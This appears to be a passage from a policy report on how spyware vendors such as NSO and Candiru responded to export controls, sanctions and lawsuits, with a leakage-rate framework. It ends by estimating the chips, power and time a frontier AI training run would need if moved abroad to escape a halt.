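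The State Department also sanctioned Zelenyuk and two of his companies under a law against the theft of American trade secrets. This was the first use of that law, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). The law lets the government act against a foreign buyer of stolen exploits even if no export rule applies to that buyer. But it requires a theft, so it would not apply to a researcher who resigned and then found new flaws for a foreign broker.

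### Controls aimed at individuals

Because people move easily between companies, the Atlantic Council recommends that governments pay more attention to individuals. Licensing authorities could ask a vendor for details of its key staff and their previous employers. Officials could then recognise someone who had broken another country's rules and was applying under a new company's name.

This would work best against well-known founders. An official who searched for Tal Dilian's name, for example, would find Circles, WiSpear and Intellexa more easily than by tracing their holding companies. But an authority that wanted to license the export could ignore what it found, and a company that sold only to governments inside the EU would usually have no export application to fill in.

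Checks on past employment would do less about ordinary researchers. An engineer who worked for QuaDream in Israel and then took a job in Barcelona has not necessarily broken any law. Refusing a licence because of that work history would punish the engineer for working at a company that Israel had licensed. It could also encourage researchers to work as freelancers or for brokers, where their names need not appear on a vendor's staff list.

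## Penalties that follow a company across borders

Researchers who leave Israel are mostly beyond the reach of its licensing officials. But their new employer will probably still rent American cloud servers, take payment in dollars and attack phones that run Apple's or Google's software. Some penalties cut a vendor off from things like these, so they still hurt after it has moved. Most of these penalties are American, because so many of the suppliers and phone platforms are. (American controls on AI chips use a similar lever.)

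### What a vendor needs in any country

According to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021), licence applications to supply NSO or Candiru, which are both on the Entity List, face a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials will normally refuse them. SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026) gives software licences and cloud infrastructure as examples of what a listed company loses.

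Suppliers sometimes act before the government does. Amazon's cloud business cut NSO off from one of its services in July 2021, four months before the listing, according to *404 Accountability not found*, a study for the Atlantic Council (Brackett and Roberts, 2025).

Treasury sanctions, which the United States has used against Intellexa, go further because they also cut a company off from American banks and investors. The Biden administration added visa restrictions for people linked to spyware. These matter most to founders who want to meet American investors or customers, and less to a researcher who sells exploits to a broker in Dubai and may never need an American visa.

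The United States also used its power as a customer. In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which forbids federal agencies from using commercial spyware "that poses a security risk to the U.S. government", as Calcalist quotes it. A vendor cannot avoid the order by moving, because the restriction depends on what the product does and who else uses it. The order also gives vendors a reason to turn down customers who might spy on American officials. But it does not ban all commercial spyware or bind state or city police.

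Criminal law applies to individuals, as the FinFisher prosecution and the Greek convictions show. Prosecutors need suspects within reach and evidence of what each one did. Vendors make the second requirement harder to meet by saying that only their customers operate the spyware.

That defence is now in dispute in Poland, where prosecutors said on 1 December 2026 that they had charged nine people in connection with the use of Pegasus. The next day, Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had "full access" to what the previous government had collected with Pegasus (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO has rejected such claims for years. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's own documents show the company running the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitoring customers' systems. If that is right, NSO's employees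 would find it harder to argue that they only sold a tool.

### NSO after the listing

NSO was already deep in debt when the Commerce Department listed it in November 2021. Lenders had lent roughly $500 million for a buyback of shares from its former owner, the American private equity firm Francisco Partners, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. The company came close to default. Its options included selling itself and shutting the Pegasus unit, and two American funds discussed taking it over and closing Pegasus, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in ABI's *Spyware Firm NSO Mulls Shutdown of Pegasus Unit, Sale of Company*.

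In August 2022 NSO co-founder Shalev Hulio stepped down as chief executive. The company announced it would lay off 100 of its 700 employees and focus on selling to NATO members, according to OCCRP's *Israel* (2022). In March 2023 its lenders handed the company to co-founder Omri Lavie. By October 2025, after years of losses, NSO was close to breaking even or slightly profitable, according to Calcalist's sources.

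The listing therefore did not put NSO out of business, and it is hard to say how much of the damage to the company came from the listing. In the same month, Israel cut the number of countries its vendors could easily sell to, which would have hurt NSO even if no American supplier had dropped it.

The two measures were probably connected, however. In 2023 Calcalist found that people in the Israeli industry overwhelmingly believed the defence ministry had changed its policy under pressure from the Biden administration. There was also a threat of further sanctions, including on individuals. The industry sources did not take part in the government's deliberations, but the timing supports their account. If they are right, much of the damage from the listing and the accompanying pressure came through Israeli export licences. Such pressure only works on a state that cares what Washington thinks,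 so it would do little about a vendor under Russian protection.

NSO's planned focus on NATO was a move towards countries with stricter rules, whereas people usually fear that controls will push companies towards countries with looser ones. It's unclear how far NSO kept to the plan. In September 2026, Citizen Lab confirmed a Pegasus infection in Serbia, which is not in NATO. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) describes this as the lab's first forensic confirmation of the year. In October, researchers reported more Pegasus targets there, including a university rector who supported anti-government protests (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*). The infections do not show when the operator bought the system, which could have been before 2022.

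### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in California in October 2019. NSO had used WhatsApp's infrastructure to target about 1,400 of the app's users with Pegasus. WhatsApp based its claims on federal and Californian laws against computer hacking and on its own terms of service, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

NSO first argued that it was immune because it acted for foreign governments. A federal appeals court rejected this, and in January 2023 the Supreme Court declined to take the case. WhatsApp also had to show that a California court could judge an Israeli company. Evidence that Pegasus code had passed through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times helped persuade the court.

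In late 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167.3 million in punitive damages. In October Hamilton cut the award to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The final judgment, reported in Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025), was for $4,447,190, less than NSO had spent on lobbying in Washington.

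The same ruling imposed a more serious penalty, a permanent injunction that barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp* reports that NSO had told the judge such an order could "force NSO out of business". A vendor can replace a cloud supplier or a bank, but it has to attack the apps that its customers' targets use. The Record's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp* reports that Hamilton refused in December to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal.

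The injunction has proved difficult to enforce. In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, saying that WhatsApp had disrupted new phishing attempts linked to the company. The attempts used malicious links, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). The evidence came from one Meta investigator, who found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical and behavioural signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp did not explain in detail how he found them, because that would help spyware vendors avoid detection.

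On 16 October Hamilton rejected WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt, for lack of "clear and convincing evidence". She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by giving so little detail, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). She found only that WhatsApp had not proved a violation, and did not rule that NSO had obeyed the injunction. Next time, WhatsApp will have to reveal its methods or risk another defeat.

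NSO's appeal covers liability, damages and the injunction. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with ten other organisations, supports WhatsApp. The appeals court had not reported a ruling by early December.

### Why victims rarely win

According to Brackett and Roberts, no victim's lawsuit against a spyware vendor in the United States or Britain had reached a final resolution by September 2025. Many victims never learn that someone has infected their phone. Those who do must work out which vendor made the spyware and which of its companies to sue. An employee of NSO's parent company testified that there was no practical difference between its staff and NSO's, although the companies were legally separate. Victims also have to pay for years of litigation, and may risk retaliation against themselves or their families.

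If they get past all this, they still need a court with jurisdiction. The table shows how differently similar complaints have ended.

| Who sued | Whom | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | NSO | United States | Won damages and an injunction; NSO has appealed |
| Apple | NSO | United States | Apple dropped the case in September 2024 |
| Widow of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi | NSO | United States | Lost on jurisdiction in May 2025 |
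| Salvadoran journalists | NSO | United States | Dismissed, but an appeals court ordered a new look in July 2025 |
| US citizen living in Maryland | Ethiopia, over FinSpy | United States | Lost because Ethiopia had immunity |
| Two Bahraini dissidents | Bahrain, over FinFisher | Britain | Courts allowed the case to proceed |

Khashoggi's widow argued that someone had used the spyware against her while she was in Virginia, but the appeals court held that this did not give Virginia's courts jurisdiction over NSO. WhatsApp, by contrast, could point to attacks that passed through its servers in California. A technology company with American servers may therefore be able to sue a spyware vendor wherever the vendor moves, while people targeted with its spyware may have no court to go to.

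British courts have been more willing to hear cases against governments that use spyware, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Such cases could make customers more careful, but they do not directly penalise the vendor.

Apple dropped its case against NSO because continuing could have exposed how it detects spyware, and WhatsApp later lost its contempt motion because of the same problem. To encourage technology companies to help outside court, Brackett and Roberts propose a law that would protect them from some lawsuits over security flaws in their products if they warned targeted users, shared information with researchers, fixed flaws quickly and offered extra protection to people at high risk. More victims would then learn about attacks, and vendors would lose exploits sooner. But victims who sued would still have to find a court with jurisdiction, and anyone using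 detection methods as evidence would still risk revealing them.

### One government's decision

The Commerce Department can take a company off the Entity List, and a president can revoke an executive order. Since 2025 the United States has become less predictable on spyware, though it has not abandoned its earlier policy. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa in December 2025. But in March 2026, Panagiotopoulos noted in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* that the White House reportedly did not plan to rescind Biden's executive order on spyware purchases.

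In September 2026 two Democratic senators and a Republican congressman asked the Commerce Department to list three more companies, all Indian, SC Media reported. They were BellTroX, CyberRoot and Sunkissed Organic Farms, the hacking company formerly called Appin. The lawmakers accuse the three of spying on Americans for more than a decade, often to influence lawsuits. The department does not have to grant the request.

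Meanwhile, American investors have been investing in the industry. In a 2025 update of the Atlantic Council's market data, Roberts and colleagues found that the number of American investors in their sample had risen from 11 to 31, making the United States the largest source of investors, ahead of Israel. These are numbers of investors, not dollars, and one deal can involve several investors, so the increase does not show that American funding tripled.

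Two of the deals were awkward for American policy. In late 2024 AE Industrial Partners invested in Paragon, whose Graphite spyware the Italian government used against human rights defenders. In early 2025 another American company, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List for more than three years.

The Entity List does not cover investment, so the Candiru investment looks more like a gap in the measure itself than the enforcement gap Roberts and colleagues call it. Treasury sanctions would have covered the investment, so if the government wanted to cut listed vendors off from capital, it chose the wrong penalty.

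Some Israeli executives told Calcalist in 2023 that they suspected the Biden administration of trying to push Israeli companies out of the market to help American competitors. They said dozens of new offensive hacking companies had opened in the United States over the previous year. These executives had a reason to make such claims, since their own companies were shrinking. But penalties on Israeli vendors could have moved some of the business to the United States even if the administration never meant to protect American firms.

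### NSO's American owners

NSO has tried hard to get off the Entity List. Removal would need the agreement of a committee that includes the Departments of Commerce, State and Defense. Panagiotopoulos counts at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024, and more than fifteen lobbying, law and public relations firms since 2018.

NSO's lobbying did not work under Biden. The company failed to get a meeting with the national security adviser, and tried to have its listing discussed when Biden met the Israeli prime minister in July 2022. Soon after the Hamas attack of October 2023, its lawyers wrote to the State Department to request an urgent meeting, stressing the need for "cyber intelligence technology". NSO did no better at first under President Trump. In May 2025 National Security Council officials refused to see its lobbyists, saying the company had not been open about why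 it wanted to meet. Approaches by the Israeli prime minister's office also failed.

NSO then found American buyers. In October 2025 Calcalist reported that a group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds had agreed to buy the company for tens of millions of dollars. That is a small fraction of what NSO had once borrowed. Simonds had also tried to buy NSO in 2023. The new owners appointed as chairman David Friedman, who was US ambassador to Israel in Trump's first term. Kabri reports in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* that executives hoped the sale would help get NSO off the blacklist and back into the American market.

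In an interview with Kahana (2025), *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president*, Friedman called the listing "political" and promised to work for its removal. The Commerce Department said it listed NSO because the company had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. The Straits Times still described NSO as blacklisted in June 2026, and no removal had been reported by early December.

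Panagiotopoulos suggests that a new American corporate structure could make the listing redundant, because the Entity List covers only foreign companies. That would depend on which parts of the business moved. An Israeli company does not become American when its shareholders change. A new American parent could buy American software freely, but it would still need a licence to send that software to NSO's engineers in Israel. NSO's spokesperson said that the headquarters and core operations would remain in Israel under the defence ministry's supervision, according to heise's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*.

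There is a good case that the purchase gives the United States some control over NSO. The American owners have assets and reputations within reach of American courts and officials, which should make it easier to collect damages or punish a breach of the WhatsApp injunction. They also want to sell to American police forces, so the government can demand better behaviour in return for access to that market. The founders have left, and the chief executive stepped down in early 2026. On this view, the listing lowered NSO's price until buyers subject to American law could acquire it.

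NSO's sale is arguably a relocation because only the ownership has moved, and the buyers hope the move will free NSO from a penalty. The same company still makes Pegasus in Israel, and Israel still decides where it may be sold. If American agencies become customers, the US government will also have a reason to protect its supplier. Other listed vendors could decide to look for an American buyer with friends in the administration.

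So far the second description fits better. The sale may have given Washington more influence over NSO, but it did not by itself limit whom the company can sell to. It would look more like control if the Commerce Department required NSO, as a binding condition of removal from the list, to sell only to approved customers and accept outside audits, and relisted it for any breach.

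## How much of the movement the controls explain

NSO's sale has an unusually clear motive. Its executives hoped American owners would help get the company off the blacklist. Most vendors never say why they moved, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from company registries, leaks and a few court files. The main datasets drawn from these sources were mostly built to study other questions.

### What the datasets can show

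The Atlantic Council's 2024 sample comes closest to a record of vendors' moves. The Council's researchers started with a list of the "most visible" vendors, using reports by Amnesty International, Citizen Lab, the Carnegie Endowment and the press. They then searched registries and commercial databases for each vendor's owners, subsidiaries, suppliers and investors. They required at least two open sources for each entity. The sample has 435 entities, with records up to 2023.

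The sample shows where a vendor had companies, but not why it put them there. A Luxembourg branch looks the same in the data whether the owners wanted lower taxes, a European sales office or a lenient licensing authority. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that vendors may cross borders for several such reasons, and it does not settle which policies would be most likely to drive them elsewhere.

In their 2025 update, Roberts and colleagues extended the records to 2024 and the sample to 561 entities in 46 countries. Of the 130 entities they added, only 43 dated from 2024. The first search had missed the other 87, which already existed, so most of the growth comes from better searching. The researchers counted a company as active in 2024 unless they found evidence that it had closed, which probably understates closures. QuaDream, for example, was still on the Israeli register in 2024, a year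 after it announced that it was shutting down.

Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, looked at the buyers instead. Their inventory for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, lists 74 governments that bought spyware or phone forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. It helps show which vendors a government has used but is much less useful for locating those vendors. It counts 56 of the 74 governments as customers of firms based in Israel or connected to it, so a vendor could leave Israel without changing that figure. The connected firms include Cytrox, which developed Predator in North Macedonia.

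SIPRI's map gives one location per company at one date, August 2025, so it cannot show movement. Bromley and Maletta withhold the companies' names in case they have included one by mistake, so even if they repeated the survey, outsiders would see only changes in national totals. The map also isn't a fully independent check on the other two datasets, because they used both to find companies.

All three datasets over-represent vendors that have already been exposed. NSO, FinFisher and Hacking Team appear most often in the Carnegie inventory, and Feldstein and Kot think this is partly because journalists concentrated on them. Hackers also published 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal data in 2015. Bromley and Maletta warn that they had more sources on Europe and North America than on China and Russia, where they found only three spyware makers in total. According to The Record, a broader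 Atlantic Council count from 2021 found about 224 companies selling surveillance and hacking tools.

Publicity makes it harder to tell what effect a control had. A vendor in the news has reasons to rename itself, close or leave even if no government acts, and the same news can lead governments to blacklist or prosecute it. The data omit vendors that moved before anyone noticed them and vendors that quietly obeyed the rules at home. Roberts and colleagues also found that registries in the UAE, the British Virgin Islands and Mexico give little or no information. The data may therefore miss many moves to the places where weak rules are the greatest worry.

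### Testing for a cause

A control is more likely to have caused a move if the vendor left soon after it took effect, gave it as the reason, and went somewhere with weaker rules. Comparing vendors under the control with similar firms outside it would be better evidence than any of these. If both groups moved equally often, the control probably made little difference.

When controls overlap, timing alone can't separate their effects. For example, Israel shortened its export list and the United States blacklisted NSO and Candiru in the same month, November 2021.

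Vendors' stated motives are also imperfect evidence. In a court filing quoted by Globes, QuaDream blamed Israel's shorter list, but also public exposure from 2018 onwards and the American listings. A vendor has reason to blame export controls for its troubles if it wants more licences, and to say it moved for the customers if it is under investigation for evasion.

| Case | What moved | Did it follow a new control? | Motive on record | Weaker rules at the destination? | Outcome |
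|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilian, Cyprus, 2008 | Legal entities | A year after Israel's 2007 export law | Avoiding Israeli approval, inferred from leaks | Yes, in practice | Moved |
| Gamma, Switzerland, 2013 | Exports (attempted) | Yes, a British licensing decision | None | Yes, fewer grounds for refusal | Applications withdrawn |
| Nexa (formerly Amesys), Dubai, 2013 | Sales company | No, opened around then or earlier | None | Unclear | Moved |
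| FinFisher, Bulgaria, 2015 | Exports, on paper | Yes, within weeks | Evasion, according to prosecutors | No, same EU rule | Closed in 2022 |
| Vupen's founders, United States, 2015 | New company | Yes, in the same year | None | Yes, until 2021 | Moved |
| Hacking Team, Italy | Nothing | Lost its global licence in 2016 | None | Not applicable | Stayed, sold in 2019 |
| QuaDream, Cyprus, 2017 | Sales company | No known change | Selling outside Israel | Yes, in practice | Closed in 2023 |
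| Intellexa, Greece, 2020 | Operations | No, followed a scandal | Escaping the scandal | Same EU rules, lenient licensing | Moved |
| Candiru, after 2021 | Researchers | Yes, two in one month | Crisis at the company | Unknown | Stayed, with fewer staff |
| Nemesis, Israel | Nothing | Yes | Licences refused | Not applicable | Closed in 2022 |
| Paragon, Israel | Nothing | Yes, but its customers stayed on the list | None | Not applicable | Stayed |
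| BlueOcean team, Spain, 2024 | Researchers | No, three years after Israel's cut | None | No, essentially the same list | Moved |
| Operation Zero, Dubai, 2024 | Legal entity | Yes, bank sanctions on Russia | Avoiding those sanctions, according to Washington | Yes | Moved |
| NSO, United States, 2025 | Ownership | Yes, four years later | Getting off the blacklist | No, still under Israeli licensing | Sold |

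The table has no column for comparisons because nobody has published one for any of these cases. On the other tests, the evidence that vendors fled regulation is weaker than usually claimed. Operation Zero has the strongest evidence, but it was avoiding financial sanctions on Russia rather than a control on exploits. A licensing rule was probably the main trigger for Gamma and FinFisher. Export rules probably also influenced Dilian's choice of Cyprus, and the American blacklist influenced the sale of NSO. For Nexa, BlueOcean and Intellexa's move to Greece, other explanations are at least as good.

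Feldstein and Kot quote Sophie in 't Veld, who drafted the European Parliament's spyware report, as saying that each time Israel tightened its licensing, several companies moved their export departments to Europe, "in particular Cyprus". If she is right, this is the best evidence that controls cause moves. But the largest tightening, in November 2021, doesn't explain the Cypriot companies whose histories are public, because Dilian and QuaDream had set up there years earlier. The best-documented responses after that date are closures and emigration. Earlier changes in Israeli policy may have pushed out other companies, but she would need to name them and give dates to show this.

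Something moved in 11 of the 14 cases, and in seven of those the destination was in the EU or the United States. That share is partly due to European registries, courts and parliamentary inquiries, which reveal moves that nobody would discover in Dubai. But vendors also have reasons to choose these places. SC Media's *Barcelona gaining reputation as spyware hub* lists the city's tax benefits, living conditions and access to the global market.

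The need for skilled recruits can keep a vendor where it is. Nearly every member of NSO's research team had worked in Israeli military intelligence, according to reporting that Feldstein and Kot cite. A vendor that left Israel would move away from its best source of recruits, which may be why QuaDream put a sales company in Cyprus and kept its engineers near Tel Aviv.

Some vendors may also have run out of money before they could move. Senior figures in the industry told Globes that Nemesis, whose export licences Israel refused or delayed, collapsed because it could not cover its salaries. Slow licensing may therefore put a small vendor out of business when a quick refusal would have led it to move abroad.

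Israel would be a good place to make the missing comparison. Spyware vendors and ordinary cybersecurity companies there hire similar people, and both went through the dispute over the courts and the war in Gaza. Only the vendors depended on the defence ministry's list of countries to which spyware could be sold. If vulnerability researchers emigrated at a much higher rate than other security engineers after November 2021, export policy would be a likely cause, although the comparison would have to exclude the blacklisted vendors. Comparing Paragon's survival with QuaDream's closure is cruder, because Paragon also had American investors.

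### The leakage rate

Experts disagree about how much export controls achieve. Bromley and Maletta say that controls and sanctions have "yielded significant results", while the Atlantic Council considers export controls "at best, a marginal utility". They differ partly because Bromley and Maletta give weight to licensing records, blocked exports and prosecutions, while the Atlantic Council doubts that rules about single transactions can govern a whole market. Neither estimates how much any control reduced spyware activity worldwide.

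The leakage rate would help to answer that. It is the share of the activity suppressed at home that reappears abroad because of the control:

leakage rate = extra activity abroad caused by the control ÷ activity at home that the control suppressed

The unit could be sales, researchers or, for frontier training, FLOP. Both quantities compare what happened with what would have happened without the control.

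As an invented example, suppose a country has ten vendors of equal size when a control takes effect. Three keep their old business, four close and three move abroad with all their customers. The control has suppressed seven vendors' worth of activity at home, and three vendors' worth has reappeared abroad. The leakage rate is 3 ÷ 7, or about 43 per cent. Dividing by all ten vendors would give 30 per cent, which is too low because the control did not reduce activity at the three that carried on.

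| Invented scenario | Suppressed at home | Reappears abroad | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vendors move with all their business | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| The same, but one of the three would have moved anyway for tax reasons | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| The three that move each lose a third of their sales | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Three move, and rivals abroad win half of the closed vendors' business | 7 | 5 | 71% |
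| Three move, and rivals abroad win all of the closed vendors' business | 7 | 7 | 100% |

In the last scenario, the control eliminates most of the domestic industry without reducing the world total, although only three of the ten vendors moved. Counting only relocations would miss more than half of the leakage. The tax scenario shows why a vendor's reason for leaving matters. A vendor that would have left anyway counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the leakage rate, so attributing every departure to the control overstates leakage.

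### When another supplier takes over

Customers that cannot build spyware themselves have good reason to look for a new supplier when a vendor disappears. Feldstein and Kot conclude from their inventory that governments moved from older suppliers, such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, to NSO, Cytrox and Candiru. They argue that as long as demand stays high, other suppliers will replace one that is sanctioned.

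Vendors clearly do replace one another, but the inventory does not show that controls caused this shift. Hacking Team had customers in 41 countries at its peak in 2015, and it never recovered from a data breach that year, which was a criminal act and not a regulatory one. NSO had been in business since 2010, twelve years before FinFisher's insolvency, and its spyware could infect a device without the target clicking anything. Some governments probably changed suppliers because the newer product was better.

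Many governments also buy from more than one vendor at once. Feldstein and Kot report that the phone of Ayman Nour, an Egyptian opposition politician, had both Pegasus and Predator on it, and they attribute both to Egyptian operators. A government with two vendors could lose one and continue with little interruption, and a list of buyers would not show the change.

A customer may replace one spyware vendor with another from the same country. RCS Lab, an Italian company, was reselling Hacking Team's spyware to Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan as early as 2012, according to Roberts and colleagues. By 2022, researchers had identified RCS Lab as the maker of the spyware Hermit. A customer that switched from Hacking Team to RCS Lab would not count toward a leakage rate for Italian controls, because the business would have stayed in Italy.

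Some buyers don't need a vendor. Feldstein and Kot cite Meta's finding that a hacking group in Pakistan downloaded a free tool called XploitSPY from a public code site, modified it slightly and used it against activists and officials. Such tools are much cruder than Pegasus, and Feldstein and Kot would count it as a success if regulation forced countries like Egypt or the UAE to settle for them. If leakage is measured by the number of contracts, the cruder tool counts as a full replacement, and a useful control could look like a failure.

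### Why nobody can compute the true rate

No one knows how large the market is. Feldstein and Kot put global sales at more than $12 billion, a figure many others have used. The Atlantic Council traced it to a 2019 New York Times article that gave no source. The Record reported an estimate of $10 billion for Israel's surveillance market alone. If both figures were right and covered the same products, Israel would account for about four fifths of the world's sales.

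Licensing records could supply some of the missing numbers. According to Bromley and Maletta, Britain and Switzerland are unusual in publishing dual-use licence data detailed enough to identify spyware, and Switzerland includes refusals. Israel's defence ministry could provide more, because it knows what its vendors sold to the countries it removed from the list. Those sales figures would give a reasonable estimate of the activity suppressed at home. Estimating what reappeared abroad would also require finding out what those customers bought next, and from whom.

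Sales through intermediaries make this harder still. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that intermediaries have enabled deals that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented. In such a deal, the spyware reaches the customer without any vendor moving, and perhaps without any licensing office having a record of the real buyer. Roberts and colleagues also describe "stepping stone" countries, whose permissive trade rules help spyware cross borders, but leave these countries out of their study of intermediaries.

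At least seven of the 12 researchers who left Candiru, or 58 per cent, joined foreign companies. This is the closest available figure for how much of the movement the controls explain, but nobody knows how many of the researchers left because of the controls, and one blacklisted company is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

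## What frontier training would need in order to move

The researchers who left Candiru could resume their work with a computer and a new employer. A team resuming frontier training abroad would also need tens of thousands of specialised chips, a data centre with as much power as a city uses, funding, and ideally a copy of the model it had been working on. Some of these can be moved abroad in a day, but others take years to put in place.

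### How many chips a run takes

During training, a model tries to predict the next piece of a text, adjusts its parameters to improve the prediction, and repeats this over vast quantities of data. Each step consists of additions and multiplications. Anyone who knows the total can work out how many chips the run needs:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

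Utilisation is the share of its theoretical speed that a chip reaches in practice, after losing time waiting for memory and other chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, uses the same relation in reverse to estimate the size of training runs when developers keep it secret, as Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) explains.

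Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a yardstick, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of that size would need about 145,000 of them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 200 megawatts. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would need only about 290 H100s in the same time.

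| Training run | Total FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed limit | 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,100 | 8.5 MW |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Almost 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| Five times GPT-6 Astra | 5 × 10^27 | 1.4 million | 2,000 MW |

*Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives the totals for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. The last row shows roughly how much compute the largest run would use in a year if training compute keeps growing about fivefold annually, as Epoch AI finds it has since 2020.

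OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a newer type of chip, Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, so it needed fewer than 290,000. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If OpenAI used 100,000 chips for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, each did the work of about 2.9 H100s. At that speed, the 5 × 10^26 run would need about 50,000 chips.

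The power needed falls by less. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, a directory entry on a Malaysian data centre that uses H100s and newer Nvidia chips, estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 584,000 H100s and uses 473 megawatts. That is 0.8 kilowatts per H100, before cooling and other overheads, which Epoch AI says add 20 to 50 per cent. At that efficiency, a 10^27 run would still draw roughly 280 to 350 megawatts, including overheads.

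A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. The 5 × 10^26 run needs about 40,000 H100s and 55 megawatts if it is spread over a year. Developers don't usually take that long, because a competitor could start later with better chips and finish first. A halt would remove most competitors, so a hidden project would have less reason to hurry. A developer could also divide the run among several data centres, which Epoch AI mentions as an option for companies that can no longer lengthen their runs.

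Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut it to a third each year. A model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would then need about 48,000 H100s instead of 145,000 for a 100-day run next year, and in less than six years it would fit under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to become more capable as algorithms improve, potentially much more, and would restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of runs.

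With a lower limit, many more places could host a forbidden run. Only a few dozen sites in the world have 145,000 H100s' worth of chips, but a university or medium-sized company could install 290 H100s in part of an ordinary data centre. A 50-megawatt site, small compared with the 99 that Epoch AI tracks, could power more than 100 runs of 10^24 FLOP at once. The number of published models doesn't show how many such runs take place. Epoch AI warns that even the number of published models above a threshold as low as 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its projections.

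Breaking a low limit is not necessarily dangerous, though. A secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal under the proposal, but with today's methods it would produce a model weaker than many already in use. The limit determines how many places inspectors have to watch, while the danger of a violation depends on how far the run exceeds the limit and which algorithms it uses.

### How fast each part could move

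Only the building time in this table comes from measurement. The other times are rough judgements.

| Part of a training run | Time to move it abroad | Matching part of a spyware vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Weeks to ship, if someone will supply them | Ordinary computers and test phones |
| Power and buildings | Up to two years to build | An office |
| Model weights | Hours or days, as a file | Exploits and the code of the attack system |
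| Staff | Weeks or months | Vulnerability researchers |
| Money | Days, unless sanctions or investors prevent it | Far smaller sums |
| Customers | Most cannot be moved | Governments, many of them outside the controls |

AI training differs from spyware development most clearly in its need for specialised chips. A vulnerability researcher can work on an ordinary laptop, which nobody can stop them from buying. But one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in AI chip production have only one to three suppliers in the world. By comparison, the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

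The main alternative to Nvidia for a state cut off from Western suppliers is the Chinese company Huawei. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, limits its output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. But a single training run doesn't need a large share of the world's chips. Epoch AI put the world total at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in November 2025. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds growth of about 3.3 times a year, which implies about 50 million now. The 5 × 10^26 run would use 0.3 per cent of them.

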